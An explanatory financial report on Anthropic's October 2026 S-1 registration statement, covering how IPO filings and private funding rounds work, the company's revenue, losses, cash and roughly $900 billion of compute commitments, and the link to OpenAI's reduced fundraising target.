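# Anthropic's October 2026 S-1 filing and investor appetite for OpenAI's funding round

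## Share listings, private funding rounds and where the two companies stood

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that develop large artificial intelligence (AI) models and compete for customers, computing capacity and investors' money. Anthropic is best known for its assistant Claude, and OpenAI for ChatGPT. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published a registration statement, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. On October 30, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had lowered the target for its private funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion.

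The two events came four days apart. The timing doesn't prove that the first affected the second, but a link is plausible. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI wanted to finish its fundraising before Anthropic's shares began trading because the two companies draw on similar investors. The article also cites a different explanation from the *Financial Times*, which relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter and linked the smaller commitments to a fall in AI stocks, not to Anthropic's filing. Weighing these explanations requires some knowledge of how share listings and private funding rounds work, because they give investors very different information.

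### Registering shares for public sale

Under US law, a company must register any offer or sale of shares with the SEC unless an exemption applies. Companies usually register an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the general public, on Form S-1. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, which investors use to decide whether to buy. According to the SEC staff's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, it usually covers the risks management sees, the planned use of the money, the main lawsuits, management's own account of the results, and audited financial statements. Companies with less than about $1.2 billion in revenue can generally qualify as "emerging growth companies" and supply two years of audited statements instead of the three required of larger companies. The emerging-growth box on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is blank, so Anthropic had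 to supply three years.

SEC staff review the registration statement for missing, unclear or contradictory disclosure and send comments, and the company revises it. The staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The company cannot sell the shares until the SEC declares the statement "effective", which it does once the staff have no further objections.

Much of this exchange can take place in private. The law firm Fried Frank (2025) recounts that the SEC began accepting confidential drafts from emerging growth companies in 2012 and extended the arrangement to every company planning an IPO in 2017. Another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), says nearly all of them now use it because it postpones disclosure and the scrutiny that follows. An article on the legal site JD Supra points out that a company can also withdraw a confidential draft if markets turn, and avoid the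 public stigma of a failed offering. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), the company must publish the statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, the meetings where it presents the shares to large investors. Counting from October 26, Anthropic could start its road show on November 10 at the earliest.

The figures in an S-1 carry weight because investors can sue if they are materially wrong. *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, a provision of the U.S. Code that dates from the Securities Act of 1933, applies if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a material fact that it needed, when it became effective. Anyone who bought the shares without knowing of the error may sue the company, everyone who signed the statement, the directors, the accountants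 who certified the accounts and the underwriters (the banks that manage and sell the offering). An early buyer need not have read the document. Directors, accountants and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they had reasonable grounds to believe the text. The company has no such defence, so it is liable even for an honest mistake. It can reduce the damages by proving that something else made the shares fall, and no buyer can recover more than the price at which the company offered the shares to the public.

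This liability did not yet cover the October 26 version, because the test applies when the filing becomes effective. But a company has little reason to publish numbers that it would have to correct within weeks, in full view of the SEC and every prospective buyer.

The cover page of that first public version left the estimated price range blank, and in its announcement of the same day Anthropic (2026) stated that it had not determined the number of shares or the price range. This is normal, because negotiation over the price has hardly begun when the document appears. Underwriters ask their clients how many shares they would buy and at what price, and record the answers in an order book. The company wants a high price because it raises more money. The underwriters also want a high price, since their fee is usually a percentage of the sale, but they have to please the clients who buy the shares.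 The range appears in an amended S-1, as Kiplinger's *What Is an Initial Public Offering (IPO)?* explains, and managers and underwriters set the final price the night before trading begins.

On October 30, investors comparing Anthropic with OpenAI had Anthropic's revenue and losses, but no official figure for what the public market would pay for its shares. The last valuation Anthropic had agreed with investors was five months old.

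### Private rounds and the figures they produce

OpenAI was instead raising money through a private funding round, in which a company sells new shares to chosen investors at an agreed price, under an exemption from registration. The company publishes no prospectus, so the public learns only what it announces or what leaks. Prospective investors see selected figures, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and an investor offering enough money can insist on seeing more. Private buyers can still sue for fraud or enforce their contracts, but the strict liability described above does not protect them because there is no registration statement.

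Announcements of private funding rounds usually lead with a valuation. If investors agree that a company is worth $80 million before they invest, that is its pre-money valuation. If they then pay $20 million for new shares, the post-money valuation is the sum, $100 million, and they own 20% of the company. The post-money valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. Nobody has offered $100 million for the whole company, and the share price comes from a small group of buyers who wanted to invest.

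A funding round can stay open to more investors after its first close, when the company takes in the first committed money. A first close below the target shows how much investors were ready to commit by that date, but the round may still grow. OpenAI's previous round grew from the $110 billion the company announced in February 2026 to $122 billion at the end of March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026).

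Revenue figures also need care because fast-growing private companies often publish annualized revenue (also called run-rate revenue), which scales up revenue from a recent period, often a month, to a full year. A company with $2 billion of revenue in its latest month has annualized revenue of $24 billion, even if it earned only $12 billion over the past twelve months. In May 2026, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue above $47 billion, a pace that would bring in about $23.5 billion in half a year. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the S-1 showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first six months of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The run-rate and S-1 figures are compatible because revenue was much lower in the early months of 2026 than in May.

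Gross and net revenue differ in how a company counts sales made through a partner. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $20. A developer that reports gross revenue records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while one that reports net revenue records only $80 of revenue. The developer keeps $80 either way, so gross reporting makes the business look larger without changing its profit.

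Counting revenue gross or net also changes how expensive a business looks, because investors often divide a company's valuation by its yearly revenue to get a revenue multiple. A developer valued at $20 billion, with yearly revenue of $1 billion gross or $800 million net, has a multiple of 20 if it counts gross and 25 if it counts net. Comparing two AI developers by revenue therefore requires checking that both count it the same way.

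Companies also report losses in several ways. Adjusted operating income leaves out costs the company chooses to exclude, such as pay in shares, so it usually looks better than the official figure. A fair-value loss makes results look worse. If a company has given an investor the right to turn a $10 million loan into shares, and those shares rise in value to $50 million, the company may have to record a $40 million loss, even though it pays out no cash and the loss arises because the company has become more valuable.

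### The two companies before October

On March 31, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a funding round with $122 billion in commitments. The post-money valuation was $852 billion, so the new money represented about 14% of the company. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each, which together made up most of the round. However, $35 billion of Amazon's commitment depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI also raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks and had an undrawn credit line of about $4.7 billion.

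In the same announcement, OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, more than 40% of it from business customers, and more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. The announcement did not include costs or losses.

Anthropic was the smaller company at that point. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February, according to Quartz (2026). On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, about two and a half times the February figure and above OpenAI's valuation for the first time. The new money represented just under 7% of the company and included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier. Anthropic, too, published no costs or losses. It also did not specify whether its run-rate revenue was gross or net, which matters because it sells through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

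Taken at face value, the two announcements imply that investors valued OpenAI at about 36 times annualized revenue in March and Anthropic at about 21 times in May. The comparison is rough because the dates differ and the counting methods may too, but it was already possible five months before the S-1.

Twelve financial firms, as well as Amazon, appear on both companies' lists of investors. They include Sequoia Capital, Coatue, Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and MGX, a state-backed fund from the United Arab Emirates. Three of the firms that Dina names as planning to invest in OpenAI's autumn round (MGX, Coatue and Sequoia) had invested in Anthropic in May. Firms like these had presumably examined private figures from both companies, so they may already have known much of what was in Anthropic's filing.

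On June 1, four days after announcing its May round, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It said in a short public notice that this gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review, depending on market conditions. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that the listing could come as soon as the autumn. Investors therefore knew for almost five months that a very large sale of Anthropic shares was probably coming, and anyone who wanted to hold back money for it could have started in June. They learned what the S-1 contained on October 26.

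### In what sense the filing was a first

Investors could see accounts that included a frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most capable AI models, before Anthropic filed its S-1. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, listed its shares in June 2026, and its investors had already received accounts that included xAI, the SpaceX-owned developer of the Grok models. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese model developers, had published prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026. Alphabet, the parent of Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, has published accounts for two decades.

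Each of these cases differs from Anthropic's. SpaceX's accounts include xAI alongside rockets and satellite internet, and Alphabet's don't separate the cost of building models from the rest of a group that earns most of its money from advertising. Zhipu and MiniMax do little besides AI, so their accounts are the closest precedent, but both companies are far smaller than Anthropic, and whether they count as frontier labs depends on how far behind the best American models a frontier lab can be.

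Press coverage of the filing was more careful than the slogan. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, wrote that the document put the company's finances on full display for the first time. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*, called it a first full look at the economics of the company behind Claude. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, called it a first real look at the company's finances. All three claims are correct, and they concern only Anthropic.

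Anthropic was arguably the first large American company devoted mainly to frontier models to publish full accounts, in a document for which it would be strictly liable once the SEC declared it effective. OpenAI had published nothing comparable by the end of October. An investor deciding that week whether to buy OpenAI shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion could read in detail about the costs, losses and contracts of Anthropic, its closest rival, but for OpenAI had only the figures that the company chose to share in private.

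## Anthropic's revenue, losses and cash in the filing

In the first six months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion, 14 times the $1.163 billion of a year earlier, and a net loss of $80.748 billion. About 99% of the loss arose outside the company's operations, mostly because its rising valuation made its convertible notes more valuable. The operating loss was $693 million.

### Revenue and operating costs

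Anthropic made its first commercial sales in 2023. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives revenue of $41 million for that year, $386 million for 2024 and $4.585 billion for 2025. Revenue was $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion in the second, together about three and a half times the total for 2025.

Operating expenses for the half were just under $17 billion. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Franzen puts sales, marketing and partnerships at $3.17 billion and personnel at $3.15 billion. Other operating costs made up the remaining $1.7 billion or so. The resulting operating loss was $693 million, about a third of the $2.14 billion loss a year earlier.

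The loss shrank because computing costs rose less than fourfold in a year while revenue rose 14-fold. Anthropic tracks the ratio of revenue to computing costs, which it calls compute efficiency. According to Tully, the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Computing costs fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026.

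EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026), citing Bloomberg, opened with operating income of $974 million for April to June 2026. Under standard accounting rules, that figure counts pay in shares as a cost but leaves out the fair-value losses on Anthropic's financing. It was the only quarterly operating profit among the results in the October 26 version. Since the first half as a whole ended in a $693 million operating loss, Anthropic must have lost about $1.67 billion on operations in the first quarter.

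### From the operating loss to the net loss

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a start-up borrows $100 from an investor, who can later exchange the note for 10 shares. If new investors then pay $25 a share, those 10 shares are worth $250, so the start-up raises the debt on its books to about $250 and records a fair-value loss of $150. When the investor converts the note, the start-up issues 10 new shares and removes the $250 debt from its books. If the share price had fallen from $25 to $15 before the conversion, the start-up would have recorded a $100 gain.

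Such a loss is real, but the existing shareholders bear it. At $25 a share, the start-up could have raised its $100 by selling four shares instead of ten. Because it didn't wait, the existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. The loss doesn't affect whether the start-up's products make money.

Anthropic had a fair-value loss of $72.388 billion in the first half of 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026), the loss was on convertible notes, derivative liabilities (obligations whose size depends on the value of something else) and simple agreements for future equity, under which an investor pays now and receives shares later. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the increase in its own valuation, which went from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May.

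Franzen found a second item in the cash-flow statement, $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. With these two items, the net loss can be rebuilt almost completely:

| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 |
| Operating expenses | −16.98 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.69** |
| Fair-value changes on notes and similar instruments | −72.39 |
| Non-cash charges on other financial instruments | −8.72 |
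| Other income, by subtraction | +1.05 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.75** |

The other income in the table is an inference. The operating loss and the two large charges total about $81.8 billion, $1.05 billion more than the net loss. If none of the $8.72 billion is already in operating expenses, Anthropic must have had other income to make up the difference. The most likely source is interest, because $50 billion held at 4% a year earns $1 billion in six months, and Anthropic ended June with far more than $50 billion.

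Anthropic's net loss also far exceeded its operating loss a year earlier. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026), a Reuters report based on a draft of the prospectus, gives a net loss of $13 billion for the first half of 2025, when the operating loss was $2.1 billion.

Losses of this kind may be nearly over. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the notes were in effect already converted, and later balance-sheet figures support him. Sirois (2026), an Anthropic shareholder, reports in the column *Everyone Sees Anthropic's $104B Loss* that shareholders' equity (roughly, a company's assets minus its debts) rose from minus $127.6 billion at the end of June to plus $7.6 billion at the end of September. Anthropic made a large net loss in those three months and its cash barely changed, so neither profits nor new investment can explain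 the increase. The most natural explanation is that notes, and perhaps other instruments Anthropic had counted outside equity, became equity during the quarter. Once a note has turned into shares, a higher share price no longer produces a loss for the company.

### Adjusted income and cash flow

Anthropic also reported adjusted operating income of $1.618 billion for the half, or 10% of revenue. It calculated this by adding $2.31 billion of non-cash costs back to its $693 million operating loss. About $2.2 billion of those costs was stock-based compensation, and the rest was charitable contributions.

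Whether an investor accepts the adjustment depends mostly on how they view pay in shares. It uses no cash, but employees would presumably want higher salaries without it, and every new share reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. The amount is also growing quickly. It was $286 million in the first half of 2025, and the 2026 figure is equivalent to more than $400,000 for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees in six months. An investor who considers this an ordinary wage cost should use the operating loss.

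Cash flow from operations was higher still, at $3.93 billion, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. Non-cash costs explain all but about $2.3 billion of the difference between this figure and the operating loss. Anthropic attributed the improvement partly to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers, and interest on its cash probably helped too.

A fast-growing company can generate a lot of cash from the timing of its payments. Suppose a company receives bills of $100 a month and pays each one after two months, so it always owes its suppliers $200. If its bills double to $200 a month, it soon owes $400, and paying late keeps an extra $200 in its bank account. Customers who pay in advance have the same effect. Once the bills stop growing, the company pays out as much each month as it is billed, so paying late adds no more cash. Part of Anthropic's cash flow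 may therefore fade as its growth slows.

Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital investment (purchases of long-lived equipment), which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion by Tully's calculation. Capital spending was low because Anthropic had mostly rented its computing capacity, and the rent already counts as an operating expense.

Anthropic made an operating loss in the half under standard accounting rules, although it took in more cash than it spent on operations and equipment. Mowshowitz concludes from the cash flow that the company "is profitable", but that is true only if pay in shares is left out.

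### Cash held and money raised

At the end of June, Anthropic held $131.651 billion. About $112.4 billion of this was cash, and short-term investments accounted for the other $19.3 billion. Tully gives a total of $122 billion, but Rijo breaks the higher figure into its two components, and Mowshowitz also gives $131 billion.

By the same date the company had raised $141.1 billion from investors since its founding. It had therefore spent only about $9.5 billion more than it had earned. Its accumulated deficit, the total of its net losses, was about $133 billion, most of which must be non-cash losses.

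Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic had spent very little of investors' money, but its past spending is a poor guide to how much it will need, because it has signed computing contracts worth several times its cash.

### Customers

As of September 30, 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 of revenue over the previous twelve months, up from 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them had brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 had brought in at least $10 million.

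Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, so the figure implies that existing customers were spending about nine times as much. This growth can reverse, because 80% of first-half revenue was usage-based and many customers had made no long-term commitment to keep buying.

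The bands don't show how much of Anthropic's revenue depends on a few buyers. Nolan reports that the five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue in that period was $33.2 billion, so those five paid about $8.3 billion, an average of nearly $1.7 billion each. Losing one of them could cost Anthropic as much as losing well over a hundred customers at the $10 million threshold. Nearly half of revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic for users.

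Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. It stands to lose that revenue if it enforces the policies.

### The third quarter

The accounts in the October 26 version stopped at June 30. Investors already had some figures for the following three months because Anthropic had presented them to prospective buyers of its shares at a meeting on October 14. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) was among the reports that gave the revenue figure within a day. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, adds an adjusted operating margin (adjusted operating income as a share of revenue) of 11%.

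Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, contains the official third-quarter figures. Revenue was $16.956 billion, up 47% on the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The adjusted operating margin was 15%, down from 19%. These unaudited results replace the slightly lower figures of $16.8 billion and 11% that circulated in October.

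Without the adjustments, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's two main reasons: $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

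Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The $5.0 billion is harder to assess because it is the entire bill for short-term computing. Anthropic needed that capacity to serve its customers and develop its models, and would have paid for it under any contract. The extra cost of renting at short notice is only the amount Anthropic paid above long-term prices.

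Adjusted operating income rose from about $2.2 billion in the second quarter to about $2.5 billion in the third. Revenue grew much faster, so adjusted operating income fell as a share of revenue.

The net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, again mostly because the convertible notes had risen in value. Operations generated $2.64 billion of cash, according to Sirois, compared with an outflow of $511 million a year earlier. Cash and short-term investments were $131.8 billion at the end of September, almost unchanged from June. Nolan's figure of $146.6 billion for the same date also includes an available credit line, which must be about $14.8 billion.

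### Whether growth had slowed

Rijo's two articles give enough figures to work out Anthropic's revenue for seven quarters. Revenue for the first and last quarters of 2025 comes from subtracting the known quarters from the half-year and full-year totals.

| Quarter | Revenue (billions of dollars) | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | – | – |
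| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 109% | 0.41 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 76% | 0.60 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 48% | 0.66 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 132% | 2.69 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% | 6.82 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% | 5.40 |

Anthropic's revenue growth clearly slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets larger, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also added less revenue than in the quarter before, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion.

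Quarterly growth in the table varies too much to read a lot into one quarter. Growth fell for two consecutive quarters in 2025, to 48%, and then jumped to 132%. Revenue grew about as fast in the third quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025, from a base more than eight times as large. At 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

Price cuts account for only a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, growth would have been about 52%. Mowshowitz puts more weight on the products, saying that users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, that its Fable model had problems over data retention, and that OpenAI's competing Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less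 AI in the summer, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The quarterly totals don't show how much of the slowdown was a summer lull, which would end by itself, and how much came from losing customers who may not return.

Anthropic warned that it did not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates and could not be sure of any growth, according to a passage quoted in Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Companies routinely include such warnings in a prospectus, but Anthropic's revenue growth had already begun to slow.

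Reuters reported in mid-October that some prospective investors had lowered the valuation they were considering to around $1.5 trillion after the latest disclosures. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, that the third-quarter revenue figure had lowered Anthropic's expected value by only about 4%.

### The missing quarter in the first version

Some critics claimed that Anthropic left its third-quarter results out of the first public S-1 to hide them. Mowshowitz replied that the company could hardly have prepared full accounts to S-1 standard in the 26 days between the end of the quarter and the filing. He predicted that the next amendment would include the results, and it did, one week later.

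Other facts count against concealment. Anthropic had given prospective investors the quarter's revenue twelve days before it filed, and the press had published it. The October 26 text already included the customer numbers for the end of September. To hide a weak quarter from buyers, Anthropic would have had to keep the figures out of the prospectus until the sale, but it published them before setting a price range.

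The critics still have a point about how the first version looked. Its most recent quarter was the only one with an operating profit, and that profit made headlines. Anthropic added the return to a loss to the prospectus on November 2, after the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI had cut its target. Investors who decided before that report had Anthropic's third-quarter revenue but not yet the official accounts showing the $567 million operating loss.

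## Anthropic's infrastructure commitments

By November 10, 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease contracts worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing capacity and the buildings and power that support it. That is almost seven times the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expects a total of $451.6 billion to fall due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Most of the $900.9 billion is not yet a debt or an expense, because suppliers have not yet provided the capacity.

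### Why the totals differ

Anthropic left the total for its infrastructure commitments blank in the October 26 version of the S-1, so journalists had to add up the contracts themselves. They got different answers because the figures in the filing cover different layers of spending and partly overlap, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

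The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* puts Anthropic's contracts with seven suppliers at about $637 billion, counting only those for which Anthropic gave a dollar amount. About $431 billion of this was minimum spending or rent. The other $206 billion was made up of upper limits and amounts Anthropic would owe only on delivery. Most of the $431 billion was minimum purchases from Google, Amazon and Microsoft ($269.4 billion in the October version) and one equipment lease ($125.2 billion). Deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion made up more than half of the $206 billion.

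*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), published in *Fortune* on the day of the filing, gives two other totals: at least $475 billion for cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. The higher figure matches the sum of the $475 billion, the $125.2 billion lease, and $150 billion for extra TPUs (Google's AI chips) between 2028 and 2031. The $150 billion is the top of a range that Anthropic estimated but left out of its table of commitments.

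*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also includes the TPU estimate in its range of $542 billion to $567 billion. It describes the other $417 billion as a deal signed on December 31, 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the filing, because Anthropic's minimum purchases and unstarted leases totaled at most about $105 billion on that date.

Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Two sums come close to this. Adding the TPU estimate to the $637 billion gives $762 billion to $787 billion. Global Data Center Hub lists $265.6 billion of minimum purchases at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by then, and about $245 billion of obligations from later agreements. These add up to about $832 billion, though some money may be counted twice.

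On November 2, Anthropic filled in the blank with $895.4 billion. Rijo reports that this figure covers contracts signed both before and after September 30. Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion on November 10. Counts based on named suppliers were bound to be lower. For example, Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name the cloud company Akamai, but Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found a commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai in that company's own filings.

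Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that the official total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under agreements without a fixed value. Including these payments would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

Anthropic published its own total three days after the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target. Investors who had already decided could have relied only on estimates, but even the lowest estimate was more than three times Anthropic's cash.

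### Suppliers and terms

Anthropic buys much of its capacity as a cloud service from suppliers that own and run the machines. Its largest cloud contracts set a minimum spend. For example, a customer that promises to spend $10 billion over five years but uses only $7 billion of computing still owes the other $3 billion. Lawyers call this payment a true-up, and contracts that charge for capacity whether or not the customer uses it are called take-or-pay contracts.

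The table shows the largest contracts that Anthropic priced individually. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

| Supplier | Billions of dollars | Period | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | True-up if Anthropic spends less |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | True-up if Anthropic spends less |
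| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Through 2029 | Upper limit, not a minimum |
| Equipment lease | 125.2 | Five years | Rent only, excluding interest |

Anthropic can also end the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, but not just because it needs less computing. The SpaceX arrangement may be easier to end. In June, before the later SpaceX deals, PitchBook (2026) noted that either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice. That would let Anthropic stop paying, but it would also let SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer, take the capacity away.

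About two-thirds or more of the money is firmly committed, depending on how it is counted. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total came from agreements that one side could still terminate or that depended on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, a site or regulatory approval. The other $681.6 billion had no such terms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) covers a narrower set of contracts, worth $671.5 billion, and classes $441.7 billion as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable.

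The longest contracts are for power and data centers. Some last 20 years, with annual price increases, take-or-pay charges and no cap on the fuel costs the supplier can pass on. Anthropic's equipment leases last five years, so it could still be paying for a gas-fired power plant long after returning the first chips the plant powered. Global Data Center Hub argues that developers can finance such plants only because a tenant has promised to pay for decades.

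### The $125.2 billion lease

Under an equipment lease, Anthropic rents the chips themselves and has them installed in a data center that another company runs for it. Anthropic calls this Anthropic Direct, and expects it to cost less in the long run and to make the company less dependent on its competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The largest lease that Anthropic disclosed requires about $125.2 billion of rent over five years, or about $25 billion a year if the payments are equal. Anthropic's entire computing expense in the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, equivalent to $17.9 billion a year. The annual rent on this one lease would be 40% higher than that. Computing spending has since risen quickly, and the rent equals about 64% of the third-quarter rate.

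The lessor appears to be the chip company Broadcom, whose equipment leases with Anthropic run for five years. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that initially lets Anthropic give Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes in place of quarterly cash payments, enough to cover about a third of the $125.2 billion. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion if it stayed outstanding for five years.

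The notes give Anthropic time to earn revenue from the chips before it pays for them. They also make the capacity more expensive and leave Anthropic with a growing debt if it doesn't earn that revenue.

### Fixed costs and revenue that can leave

Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, and those customers can often cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. Anthropic, however, must keep paying for much of its capacity for years. In the filing, Anthropic warned that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

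Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, or sales that customers had agreed to but Anthropic had not yet delivered. Anthropic has been trying to raise this amount by offering lower prices to large customers that accept a minimum spend over several years. The $10.8 billion equals a little over 1% of the November commitments.

According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic says its computing costs fell as a share of revenue because sales grew faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance. In the third quarter, the company spent $9.86 billion on computing, or 58% of revenue. But if revenue dropped by 20% and computing costs stayed the same, that share would rise to 73%.

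Anthropic could still have cut that bill fairly quickly, because about half of it was for capacity under short-term commitments. It will have less freedom to cut spending as the multi-year contracts begin. The $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September is already 1.8 times the third-quarter rate of computing expense.

Anthropic's contracts are also riskier together than they look individually. Franzen reports Anthropic's warning that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements and threaten its access to essential resources. If falling behind on a chip lease gave a cloud supplier the right to suspend service, and the supplier did so, Anthropic would have less capacity to serve customers who pay by use, and its revenue would fall just when it needed money to catch up.

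Although customers are free to leave, existing ones greatly increased their spending over the year to September. But some of the contracts that their payments have to cover last until 2045.

### Two cases for future revenue

How large the commitments are relative to revenue depends almost entirely on growth. Both cases below start from third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion a year, and use the payment schedule from November 10. In the first, revenue stays at that level. In the second, each 12-month period from October 2026 brings in 50% more than the one before, starting from $67.8 billion. Growth of 50% a year would be a sharp slowdown, since revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone.

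| Billions of dollars, unless stated | Revenue stays flat | Revenue grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | 67.8 | 101.7 |
| Commitments due in the same period | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | 288 | 955 |
| Commitments in the same period | 451.6 | 451.6 |
| Commitments as a share of that revenue | 157% | 47% |
| Years of revenue needed to equal all $900.9 billion | 13.3 | 4.1 |

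If its revenue stayed flat, Anthropic could not pay for what it has ordered. By the end of 2030, it would owe about $163 billion more than it took in, before salaries and other costs. The cash and investments it held in September would cover about $132 billion of that gap. Dropping every conditional or terminable agreement would lower its total commitments to about ten years of revenue, but it would hardly help at first, because those agreements account for only about $4.3 billion of the payments due in the first 12 months.

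The commitments would be hardest to meet in the late 2020s. After the first 12 months, they average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, then about $30 billion a year until 2045. If Anthropic survived until then, it could meet the later payments even at its present revenue.

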